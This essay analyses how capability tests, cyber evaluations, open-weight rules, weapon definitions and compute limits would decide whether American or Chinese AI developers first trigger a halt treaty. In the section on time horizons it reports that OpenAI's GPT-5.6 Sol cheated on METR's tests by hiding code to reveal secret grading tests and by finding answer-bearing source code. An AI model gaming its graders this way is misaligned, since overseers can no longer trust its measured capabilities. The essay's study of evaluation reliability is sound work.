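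The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, looked only at hacking and compared V4 and another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, with older American ones. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched the best models released four months before it. On simulated company networks, where a model has to carry out a long attack by itself, it matched one released almost seven months earlier. V4 did worse there, scoring below an American model that was seven months older and had not been at the frontier when it was released. AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months through most of 2025, so its headline range of four to seven months was an improvement for China.

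AISI warned against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from these results, and against assuming that Chinese developers would soon match the jump in hacking ability that two American models had made in April. A test published later that month suggested that they had not. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covered a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. In a simulated 32-step attack, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the strongest American models reached 28.5. The institutes also gave the models 41 known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser. The American models built attacks that could take over the target in 20 cases on average, while Kimi K3 built none.

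In December 2026 ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, put the overall American lead at six to seven months, though its writer suspected the real lead was about two months longer. Epoch dates models by public release, but Anthropic and OpenAI often keep their most capable models in-house for months, while Chinese labs tend to release theirs quickly. If a halt agreement counted a model from the day it existed, American developers would cross the threshold even earlier than the release dates suggest.

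Other measures give different impressions. Bloomberg Intelligence calculated in October that the top Chinese model trailed by just 3 percent on LiveBench, a set of questions and puzzles, down from 15 percent earlier in the year, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). Less than two months later, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* listed the best Chinese model at 47 on a different index, against 65 for the best American one, and reported that the gap could grow to nine months. That index had just changed its method in a way that set the Chinese models back somewhat. A percentage difference in scores is also a poor measure of how many months a model lags unless one knows how fast scores are rising.

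Using any of these figures to predict a crossing order has a further problem. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, distinguishes a backward-looking gap from a forward-looking one. The backward-looking gap, which nearly all published estimates measure, is how long ago the leader had the ability that the laggard has now. A halt threshold would lie ahead of both countries, so negotiators would need the forward-looking gap, which is how long the laggard will take to reach a level it has not reached yet. Estimating that gap requires a forecast that depends on assumptions about chips, talent and how much AI speeds up its own development.

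### Robots, drones and surveillance

People who think China leads in AI are usually thinking of things these tests don't measure. A JPMorganChase report describes China's emphasis on factories and robots as a bet that adoption and scale will matter more than frontier capability. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 295,000 new industrial robots in China in 2024, more than half the world total. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, put China "way ahead" in some areas of capability.

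None of this is comparable to CAISI's table. The robot figure counts factory robots, most of which repeat movements that an engineer has programmed. As far as public reporting shows, no institute has put American and Chinese drones or surveillance systems through the same tests and published the results, and militaries have good reason not to help with this. Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* describes Chinese work on using models for surveillance and military operations. That work is evidence of what Chinese institutions want to do with AI, but not evidence that they do it better than American ones.

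Zilan Qian, who studies AI development and regulation at the research organization GovAI, thinks many claims of Chinese advantage are ill-informed. She says people mistake ambitions for achievements, resources for useful capabilities and single examples for the whole picture. The first mistake often comes from central government policy documents.

China's commonly cited advantages in electricity, talent, and data look weaker on inspection. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and electricity cannot replace the advanced chips that China lacks. Some prominent researchers have returned to China from America, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at US institutions in 2019, 87 were still at US institutions in 2025. Chinese makes up about 1.1 percent of web content, so laboratories in both countries begin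 by training on much the same, mostly Western, web text. The later stages of training, which now produce more of the gains, need specialized data that Chinese companies still often buy.

Qian addresses Americans who oppose any slowdown because of China, and her evidence concerns frontier models, so it does not settle who builds better drones. But it is a useful warning for a negotiator who wants robotics on the list because China is widely assumed to be ahead. If Chinese developers were behind in the specific skill the treaty named, the trigger would halt an American company instead.

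Dario Amodei had argued that the United States could slow down only by as much as its lead over China. When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer. She wrote that, judging by the policies, the implicit answer was "the larger, the better." A government that thinks this way would find it hard to accept any trigger that American companies would meet first.

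### Who would cross first?

A cyberattack trigger would very probably catch an American company. In September 2026 OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities. It was the first OpenAI model to reach that level, which covers models that can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. If a treaty had copied OpenAI's wording, OpenAI would have crossed the threshold by its own assessment. The hacking tests from July give no reason to think that a Chinese developer was close behind.

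American negotiators could still look for a cyber trigger that suited them better, such as one based on the price of an attack. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 with either of the older American models it used for comparison, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. V4 got less far in the attack, but on the short tasks that both it and its American counterpart always solved, it cost 28 cents a task and the American model cost $12.50. If the trigger were meant to stop hacking that any criminal could afford, a Chinese model might be the first to meet it. This is an inference from prices, and no government is known to have proposed such a trigger.

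For help with biological and chemical weapons, the order is less certain. V4 scored almost as well as GPT-5.5 on science questions, which suggests a shorter gap than in hacking, though Righetti's caution about such tests applies. Much would depend on whether the trigger was based on a model's knowledge or on the help a user can actually get. American companies keep most of their best models on their own servers, where they can monitor users, block requests and ban accounts. Publishing a model's weights removes those protections, and AISI noted that people who have the weights can often easily undo training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. An American delegation could reasonably argue that a weaker model that answers such requests is more dangerous than a stronger one that doesn't.

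The evidence on automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of improving AI, is contradictory. The skill that matters most here is coding by autonomous agents, and ChinaTalk considers it the area where China appears closest to the United States. Gradient Flow, a newsletter on data and AI, says the American advantage in coding agents is large and does not appear to be shrinking. CAISI's two software tests could support either view, since V4 was 7 points behind on the public test and 34 points behind on the secret one. AI research also requires experiments, which need chips, and American laboratories have far more of them.

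An American developer would therefore probably cross first, and Washington would have most reason to resist this trigger under a national halt. The Council on Foreign Relations article suggested that the gap may already be widening because American firms use AI to speed up the development of their next models. A national halt would stop them just as that advantage began to grow. A Chinese delegation could sincerely ask for this trigger on safety grounds, because researchers in both countries worry about AI systems that improve themselves faster than people can check them.

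Loss of control is harder to turn into a test, so negotiators might settle for a trigger based on events, such as an AI system attacking an outside organization without instructions. The Hugging Face break-in would arguably have met it, and OpenAI would have had to stop. But such a trigger would catch only accidents that become public, so a country whose companies could keep their accidents quiet would seem to cross the threshold later, or never. For the trigger to work, each government would first have to oblige its own companies to report incidents, as Triolo advises.

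The release of open weights is the only trigger that would clearly leave China exposed. 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization that also publishes on AI risk, notes that most leading Chinese companies publish their best models, which has made those models popular worldwide, including in the United States. DW links this strategy to American curbs on high-end chips, which pushed Chinese companies toward "good enough" technology that anyone could download. American companies also publish some models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b in 2025, but keep their strongest ones closed. In AISI's mid-2026 tests, GLM-5.2 was the most capable open model at hacking, and Kimi K3 then beat it.

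A treaty might ban publishing the weights of any model that could complete AISI's 32-step attack. Kimi K3 did so in one of ten attempts. At least four closed models had done it earlier, two of them in six and seven of ten attempts, but the ban would not affect the companies that made them. It would therefore restrict a Chinese company for a capability that American companies had reached first. The ban would have a strong safety justification, since nobody can recall a published model, but a Chinese negotiator would also be right to object that it punished the way Chinese companies do business.

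An open-weight trigger would have less effect than the other triggers if it stopped only publication. Moonshot could keep training and sell access to its models, as OpenAI does, though it would lose users abroad who want to run a model on their own computers. Washington would get a real halt only if the treaty also stopped the company's further training, which is difficult to justify if the danger lies in publication.

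### What each side already calls dangerous

Negotiators could start from lists of AI dangers that institutions in both countries have published. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organization, released a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework. It sets red lines for intolerable dangers and yellow lines for early warnings. The laboratory then tested models from several countries in seven areas: hacking, biological and chemical risks, persuasion and manipulation, uncontrolled AI research, deception, self-replication and collusion between AI systems. It found that no model had crossed a red line. Most had crossed the yellow line for persuasion, but none had crossed the yellow lines for hacking or uncontrolled AI research.

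China's national AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, published that September under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration of China, covers a much wider range of risks. It includes cyberattacks, loss of control, and the spread of knowledge about nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. It also includes effects on public opinion and social order, and the risk that defects in open-source models spread to everything built on them. The framework is a guide to managing risks and sets no level at which a developer must stop.

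American companies have shorter lists. OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework in April 2025 and has since tracked only biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI that improves itself. Google DeepMind, by contrast, added harmful manipulation to its framework in September 2025. That framework also covers weapons of mass destruction, hacking, AI research, and models that might deceive their overseers.

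The Shanghai framework and both American ones share a core of hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and runaway AI research. American developers would probably cross the thresholds in these fields first. Beijing could therefore favor its own program by proposing OpenAI's list, and an American delegation would have trouble explaining what was wrong with it.

If Beijing also wanted persuasion on the list, it could cite Google DeepMind and the Shanghai test results. Washington would have to look beyond the American companies' lists for triggers that suited it. Open-weight release could be one, and autonomous weapons could be another if the definition favored Washington.

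### The definition of an autonomous weapon

States have argued about that definition for more than a decade in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. These weapons are usually described by what they do. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) explains that they can select and engage targets without human intervention in either step. A weapon can fit that description without containing AI, and the person who switches it on may not know what it will hit or when.

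In April 2018 China submitted a position paper with a much narrower definition. It listed five basic characteristics of a lethal autonomous weapon:

1. It carries enough force to kill.
2. It acts without human intervention or control during the whole of its task.
3. Nobody can stop it once it has started.
4. It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
5. It can learn from its surroundings and expand its abilities beyond what people expect.

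If a weapon must have all five, an operator's off switch or a list of permitted targets takes it out of the category. Hardly any army would want to buy a weapon that it could neither stop nor aim. That same month, China's delegation said it would support a ban on using fully autonomous weapons. The American analyst Elsa Kania noted that the Chinese air force published details of a competition for autonomous drone swarms the same day. Critics concluded that China's proposed ban covered a weapon nobody was building and left out the ones China was building.

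The charge is plausible, but the paper alone does not prove it. The five conditions also exempt nearly everything that the United States and Russia were building, so they gave China no special advantage over its rivals. China may have wanted to outlaw only the worst case, on which agreement was possible. In 2022 it proposed separating "unacceptable" autonomous weapons, with much the same five features, from "acceptable" ones that people can always suspend. Its definition stayed similar for four years, though it had no reason to change it in that time.

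The US Defense Department has used a broad, functional definition since 2012. It could do so because the rule governs how the department approves its own weapons and does not ban them. When a text might impose duties on the United States, American diplomats have sought to change the duties themselves. In early September 2026, Le Poidevin's *Opposition by US and Russia raises doubts over autonomous weapons talks outcome* (2026) described doubts that the Geneva talks would produce agreed rules, because the United States and Russia objected. Later that month, the Washington Post reported that the two countries had forced negotiators to remove key safeguards from the proposed framework, including a requirement that humans review targets selected by AI. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which relayed the Post's findings, also included complaints from Human Rights Watch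 about the deletion of provisions on the design and development of weapons, and on whether people could explain and trace what a system had done.

The expert group reached consensus on the elements of a possible agreement but did not decide whether it would be binding. In October, 163 states backed a UN committee resolution calling for negotiations on an agreement. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, had proposed negotiating a binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026). The convention's review conference, which met in Geneva for five days in November, instead gave experts two more years to develop an instrument and to recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief,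 called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity. Advocacy groups blamed Russia and the United States, among others, for the weak language.

China and the United States gained similar freedom in different ways in this case. China wrote a definition that almost nothing met, while the United States accepted a broad definition and worked to remove the obligations attached to it. States could use either method in an AI halt agreement. A delegation that lost the argument over the capability trigger could accept it and then narrow the list of what a developer must stop doing.

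The same history makes autonomous weapons an unreliable trigger for either side. Under the functional definition, both countries might already have crossed the threshold when they signed, leaving a treaty mostly about grandfathering, while under China's five conditions probably neither would ever cross it. Either government could also decline to join. Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit* reported that neither signed a 2026 declaration on the military use of AI, partly, officials said, because governments did not want to weaken their competitive edge. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* recorded American and Russian opposition to two UN resolutions that only urged states to work on the dangers.

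### Would a halt on American companies slow China too?

So far this comparison has assumed that a Chinese developer would keep advancing at the same speed while an American one made no progress. ChinaTalk's December article gives a reason to doubt this, because it also estimates that Chinese developers would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow American work.

The article compares trailing laboratories to a cyclist who saves energy by riding in the leader's slipstream. A laboratory a few months behind can copy proven techniques and buy training data for a fraction of its original price. It can also use distillation. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, points out that distillation has many legitimate uses, and OpenAI offers its business customers tools for it. The dispute is about companies that distill models against the owner's terms. In testimony to a Senate committee, Toner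 (2026) cited Anthropic's finding that three Chinese companies had used over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its models. Anthropic later counted 151 million exchanges by Alibaba in three months, according to 80,000 Hours.

The top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, calculated from past trends in capabilities and computing power that this should produce a lead of about 13 months. It then estimated that distillation recovers about half of that lead, or 6.5 months. Sixteen is four doublings, so by these estimates each doubling of computing power is worth a little over three months, and distillation helps Chinese companies as much as having four times as many chips would.

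IFP's estimate rests on scarce evidence, as ChinaTalk acknowledges, and some who follow Chinese laboratories closely doubt that distillation explains so much. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* looked at what the three accused companies had used Anthropic's models for and judged the impact "very mixed". Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill* objected that people in Washington had begun to speak as if every Chinese laboratory distilled, when only three of many had been accused. The companies that publish the numbers also have an interest in them. Anthropic says China is close because of distillation and loopholes in export controls, and both explanations support policies that would protect its business.

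If the estimate is roughly right, it changes the worked example from the previous section. Suppose a national halt stopped every American developer today and China's computing power kept growing at its usual rate. Chinese developers, now about 6.5 months behind, would reach the American level in about 6.5 months if they kept up their present speed by learning from existing American models, or in about 13 months if they had to rely on their own chips alone. They would probably reach parity somewhere between those two dates, which is later than the headline gap implies.

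Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* examined how laboratories with fewer chips keep pace. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, and several companies copied OpenAI's first reasoning model within months. The methods these laboratories use are much better for catching up than for overtaking. A Chinese developer that had drawn level with a halted American one would have nobody to follow. It would have to find new techniques itself and would probably slow down, but it would still make progress while the American developer was halted.

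That is why ChinaTalk's reassuring conclusion does not apply to a halt. The article found that if the United States slowed down, it would lose some of its lead but probably not all of it. By IFP's rule, American laboratories could give up half their computing power and lose only about three months. A complete stop with no end date would eventually erase any lead. The article is more useful for judging a treaty that slowed both countries by different amounts, or one that stopped American developers for only a few months.

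The countries would also care whether a halt banned training or release. If American companies had to stop training but could still sell access to their models, Chinese laboratories could keep learning from them, whereas a ban on releasing new models would cut off their source of new material. In ChinaTalk's example, following American work saves China six months, and American companies hold each model back for six months longer, so the balance between the two countries may hardly change. An American delegation that expected to cross the threshold first would therefore lose much less from a ban on release than from a ban on training, and the reverse would be true for a Chinese delegation.

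American companies are trying to make their models harder to distill. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new defenses have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, though it expects attackers to find ways around them. If the defenses hold, China might fall further behind before any agreement, but the progress it still made would not depend on American models, so a later halt on American companies would do little to slow it.

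Of the things China depends on other countries for, chips would be the hardest to replace quickly. 80,000 Hours reports that by the end of 2027, about two-thirds of China's AI computing power will come from American chips that Chinese companies buy legally, smuggle or rent abroad. A halt that applied only to American developers would not reduce that supply and might increase it. American companies now want every advanced chip Nvidia can make. If some of them had to stop training, Nvidia would have chips to spare, and its chief executive has already argued for selling more to China.

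## How can the choice of test change who crosses first?

The people who run a test decide how to score it, what tools the model gets and how many tries it has. Some of those decisions have changed leading models' scores by more than the gap between American and Chinese developers. A delegation that failed to change which capability a treaty named could still try to change how evaluators measured it.

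### Three readings for one model

The best-known measure of how much work an AI system can do without help is the time horizon, which METR, a research non-profit, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and gives the same tasks to a model. It then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the time a person needs. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours, however long the model takes.

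A treaty could turn this into a trigger, say a 50% horizon of 40 hours, or one working week. In June 2026 METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same software. In one case Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests that would grade its work. In another it dug out source code that contained the expected answer. The result depended on what METR did with such attempts:

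| How METR counts an attempt in which the model cheated | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Not at all | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

Each rule has a reasonable defense. Sol did not do the assigned work when it cheated, so marking those attempts as failures seems fair. But if the trigger concerned hacking, breaking into the grading system might be exactly the skill the parties feared. Excluding the attempts seems neutral, but it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. As a result, the second interval extends to more than a year of round-the-clock work.

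METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that readings above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. METR instead relied on other test scores and the long-term trend to conclude that Sol was not far beyond other leading models. An official applying the 40-hour trigger would have less freedom to look beyond the figures. Sol falls short of the trigger under the strict scoring rule, though 40 hours is at the edge of the margin of error, and crosses it under either of the other two. METR also believes that prompts and the exact wording of tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so a drafter could influence the result before anyone chose a scoring rule.

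### Two scores on one day

ARC-AGI-3, run by the ARC Prize Foundation, is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games that come without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal. When GPT-6 Astra came out in September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported two scores for it, 62.7 percent and 99.9 percent. The model and the games were the same for both scores, but ARC Prize had changed the harness, the software that connects a model to a test.

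With the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write down. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between moves and compressed long conversations so that Astra could reuse earlier work. Astra scored higher with the Provider Adapter and cost less to run, about $19,000 compared with $26,000. Even with its reasoning setting turned off, it scored 96.7 percent with the Provider Adapter, far above its best result with the Standard harness. If a treaty set the threshold at 90 percent, the choice of harness alone would decide whether OpenAI had to stop.

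ARC Prize defends both harnesses. The Standard harness tests every company's model under the same minimal conditions, and the other measures what a model can do with features its developer designed for it. OpenAI had argued for the second approach in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), after GPT-5.6 Sol scored poorly. A company trying to avoid a halt could cite ARC Prize's own reasons for keeping the test minimal.

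Mixing the two is also easy. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* found that many outlets, including its own, had compared Astra's 99.9 percent with Sol's 7.8 percent. Sol's figure came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison was with 62.7 percent.

A model's time horizon depends on the success rate required. In late 2025, on a task set that METR has since replaced, Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes. Its 80% horizon, for tasks it completes four times in five, was only 27 minutes, according to METR's *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*. Newer models have far exceeded both figures, but treaty drafters would still have to choose between the two standards.

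### What the differences are worth in months

UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) estimated from METR's data that the tasks leading models can complete have doubled in length every 4 to 4.2 months since late 2024. At four months per doubling:

Months of progress = 4 × log₂(higher reading ÷ lower reading)

The logarithm counts how many times the lower reading must double to reach the higher one. Sol's highest reading is about 24 times its lowest, or 4.6 doublings, which take roughly 18 months. The two readings for Opus 4.5 differ about 11-fold, or 3.4 doublings, which take roughly 14 months. Both gaps are well over the seven months by which Chinese models trail on average.

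These are rough conversions. The 270-hour reading is far outside the range METR trusts, and UK AISI based the doubling time on 80% horizons, while METR gave 50% horizons for Sol. In February, UK AISI estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months for hacking tasks, which would make both periods longer, but two models released in April beat that trend by a wide margin.

### Why a stricter test usually leaves the order alone

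A treaty would apply one rule to both countries, and a stricter rule would delay both. Suppose the trigger is a horizon of 160 hours, about a working month, and horizons double every four months. State A's best model has a horizon of 40 hours, which must double twice, so A crosses in month 8. State B's has a horizon of 10 hours, which must double four times, so B crosses in month 16. If a stricter scoring rule divides every reading by four, A crosses in month 16 and B in month 24, so A is still first by eight months.

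For the order to change, the rule has to affect the two models differently. If the strict rule cut A's reading to 5 hours, because A's model cheats a great deal, and left B's at 10, A would cross in month 20, four months after B. In general, the leader's reading has to fall, relative to the follower's, by a factor of more than:

2^(lead in months ÷ doubling time in months)

With a seven-month lead and a doubling time of four months, that factor is about 3.4. Epoch AI found gaps of four to fourteen months, which give factors from 2 to a little over 11.

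Sol's 24-fold spread would exceed all of these if Chinese models never cheated. As far as public reporting shows, nobody has checked whether they do. *Some (over) simplified explanation to the METR anthropic article*, an informal analysis on the forum LessWrong, noted that METR's newer task set included no Chinese models. Chinese models might cheat as often as Sol, and then the choice of rule would hardly affect who crosses first.

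A country's crossing date also depends on its most advanced developer, and the United States has several advanced developers. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* pointed out that, under the strict rule, Sol was roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind its Claude Mythos. A treaty that penalized cheating heavily would have hurt OpenAI relative to Anthropic, but Anthropic would still have triggered a halt for the United States.

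Changing the reliability standard can reverse a ranking, as it did for two American models. At 50 percent reliability, Opus 4.5 was well ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which METR put at 2 hours and 42 minutes. At 80 percent it was slightly behind, with 27 minutes against 32. But METR's margin of error for the OpenAI model at 50 percent ran from 75 to 350 minutes, which includes the Opus figure, and the five-minute difference at 80 percent is no more certain. Statisticians commenting on *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, another LessWrong post, suggest that 80 percent horizons depend heavily on the assumptions of the model that analysts fit.

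A correction to the statistics can also affect models unequally. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a fix that cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20 percent and older ones by less. By the formula above, a 20 percent cut corresponds to about 1.3 months, far too little to reverse a seven-month lead, but it could matter if two countries were nearly level. Cold War specialists had a similar technical dispute over the formula used to estimate the size of Soviet nuclear tests from their seismic tremors.

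### What a negotiator could change

Under a national halt, the leading country wants its own models to look weak and its rival's to look strong. Each side would have reason to favor tests that contradict its own publicity. American officials could favor the tests that DeepSeek uses to advertise near-parity, and Chinese officials could favor those on which CAISI found DeepSeek eight months behind. The table lists what each side would want if the United States is ahead.

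| Choice | Washington's preference | Beijing's preference | Evidence that it affects the two countries' models differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Public tests, especially ones that Chinese developers report | Secret tests and long tasks | Strong |
| Safeguards during testing | On | Off | Strong on the difference in safeguards, missing on its size in scores |
| Elicitation | Basic software, small budget | Developers' own tools, large budget | Mixed |
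| Pass mark | Low, with partial credit | High, for complete success only | Moderate, from one hacking test |
| Reliability | One success | Success in most attempts | Moderate, from ten attempts per model |
| Human baseline | Short times for the longest tasks | Long times for the same tasks | Indirect |
| Test language | Chinese | English | Almost none |

Some of these preferences would reverse under a collective halt, because the leader would gain from an early stop and so would want evaluators to get the highest possible score from its own model.

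Of the ways to shape a threshold, the choice of benchmark has the best evidence behind it. CAISI committed to its list of tests before seeing DeepSeek's results, so it did not reach its less favorable estimate by picking the tests that made the model look worst. A similar disagreement arose over GLM-5.2. Its developer, Z.ai, placed it between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding, but CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, the secret programming test.

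A favorable list of tests could make the two countries look level. Moonshot published results for Kimi K3 on 35 benchmarks, and by scaling01's count the model beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of them but Claude Fable 5 on only 12. A rule based on the majority of those tests would therefore still have put an American model first.

Developers can prepare for public tests. *How to game the METR plot* argued that only 14 of METR's tasks at the time fell between one and four hours, most of them hacking or machine learning exercises, and that a company could buy similar problems to train on. The post offers no evidence that a Chinese laboratory did so, and says that American ones target these skills for commercial reasons. Testing a different field has a larger effect. METR (2026) reported horizons 40 to 100 times lower for computer tasks that depend on vision. If those horizons also doubled every four months,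 a trigger based on such tasks would come about two years later than one based on software. There is no evidence that this would delay one country more than the other.

Testing with or without safeguards may be the most likely way to reverse the order in which programs cross a threshold. In their July hacking tests, UK AISI and CAISI tested the American models with system-level safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests, switched off, although the public versions have them on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but never refused on ten tasks that required building a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw).

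If the treaty required evaluators to test the public version of each model, a strong American model could score close to zero because its filters blocked the test tasks, while a weaker Chinese model could cross the threshold. Washington could argue that criminals can only use the public version, and Beijing could answer that the company's staff or the US military might use the unfiltered one. The size of the effect is unknown because CAISI scored capability with the filters off and used the public versions only to measure refusals and resistance to attack.

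The evidence is mixed on whether limited elicitation holds back American or Chinese models more. UK AISI capped each hacking task at 2.5 million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes, and said that recent models gain the most from a higher limit. Since Chinese models perform like American ones from several months earlier, a tight cap should hold back the leading American models more. But when AISI raised the limit twentyfold on a larger set of short tasks, the Chinese models still matched the same American ones. AISI also thought it had slightly underestimated the open models, because it had made no special effort to elicit their abilities. CAISI used Z.ai's own prompt for mathematics and reported that scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without it.

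The harness, the software around the model, could matter more. Astra gained 37 points from its developer's features, but ARC Prize's post covers no Chinese model, so it does not show whether Chinese developers' software would help their models as much. Evaluators can run an open model on their own machines and build any software around it, but with a closed model they need the company to supply features such as the preserved reasoning. A company close to a threshold would have little reason to help.

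The pass mark matters most when models can earn partial credit. ExploitBench, which uses the 41 Chrome flaws, awards points for each stage on the way to taking over a program. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent in one evaluation, and GPT-5.5 had scored 41 percent in CAISI's tests earlier in July. Both would have crossed a pass mark of 30 percent. If only complete takeovers counted, the strongest American models would have crossed the threshold and Kimi K3 would not. Washington would therefore prefer the lower mark, because a Chinese developer would then have to stop sooner after an American one. Near the pass mark, the details of a run could decide whether a model crosses it, since GLM-5.2 scored 21 percent in one of these two evaluations and 24 percent in the other.

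Requiring repeated success instead of a single success has a similar effect. UK AISI reported in May that GPT-5.5 had completed the institute's 32-step network attack in three of ten attempts and a later version of Mythos Preview in six. Kimi K3 completed it once in July. If one success is enough, Kimi K3's Chinese developer crossed the threshold about three months after the American developers. If the rule requires success in at least half of the attempts, Mythos Preview had crossed by May and Kimi K3 had not in July.

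The number of attempts a test allows can also change the result. If a model succeeds one time in ten, it has a 65 percent chance of at least one success in ten tries but only a 27 percent chance in three. The LessWrong analysis calculated that Chinese models could equal the best Western ones on METR's older data by trying each task twice, and still cost less. That assumes each try is independent, but in practice a model may get stuck at the same place every time. An evaluator could run DeepSeek V4 Pro on the network attack about 70 times for the price of one attempt with Opus 4.5, but the extra attempts would not help if the model failed at the same step each time.

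Human baselines are less useful for changing who crosses first. According to a review of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR paid people extra for speed or success and used only the times of those who finished. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took the median of those who completed each level. Timing faster people would make every task look shorter and lower every model's time horizon, so only a mistake about particular tasks would affect the two countries differently.

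Such mistakes are most likely on the longest tasks. UK AISI has timed people on just over a third of its tasks and relies on experts' estimates for the rest. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) has measured human times for only 5 of its 31 longest tasks. The longest tasks mainly affect the scores of the strongest models, which are American. If the experts' estimates were twice the true length, the leader's horizon could be overstated by up to a factor of two, or about four months of progress. Washington would gain by arguing that the long tasks take less time than estimated.

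There is hardly any evidence on whether a test's language favors one country's models. In an earlier evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, CAISI gave seven models both MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in English, and MMMLU, a multilingual test. Scores spread over five points on MMLU-Pro and ten on MMMLU, but the tests differ in more than language. Qian observes that laboratories in both countries train on much the same web text, which is a reason to doubt that questions in Chinese would help Chinese models much. Evaluators could find out fairly cheaply by translating one test and running both countries' models on both versions.

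## How can limits on computing power favor one country?

A compute threshold seems to avoid most of the arguments over tests, because nobody has to choose a harness or decide whether a model cheated. An inspector multiplies the number of chips by their speed and running time, then compares the result with the treaty's limit.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that the leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as their Chinese counterparts, even counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Suppose the largest American training run also used 16 times as many FLOP as the largest Chinese one, and runs in both countries grew fourfold a year. A Chinese developer would then reach any FLOP limit two years after an American one, although Chinese models are only about seven months behind on capability tests. Under a national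 halt, China would therefore want a threshold based on compute, while the United States would want one based on capability.

The gap between single runs is probably smaller than 16-fold, because a country short of chips can still put many of them into one project. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) noted that export controls affect individual training runs less easily than a whole industry. If the largest American run were only four times the size of the largest Chinese one, the Chinese developer would cross the threshold a year later, a delay still longer than seven months.

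### MIRI's limits

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would have preferred to limit AI capabilities directly, but it chose to limit FLOP because a developer can estimate them before a model exists. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* adds that outsiders can check the count by monitoring chips. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) say that a FLOP count combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in one number, so a regulator needs only one threshold. Both organizations call the measure imperfect because a developer with better data or methods can get a better model from fewer FLOP.

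The full proposal, which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, set out for a coalition led by the United States and China, has four main rules on training:

- It prohibits training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Developers must declare runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, get approval and accept monitoring.
- It prohibits post-training, the refinement that follows the first round of training, above 10²³ FLOP.
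- People may keep using models made before the agreement, whatever their size, and may refine them up to the post-training limit.

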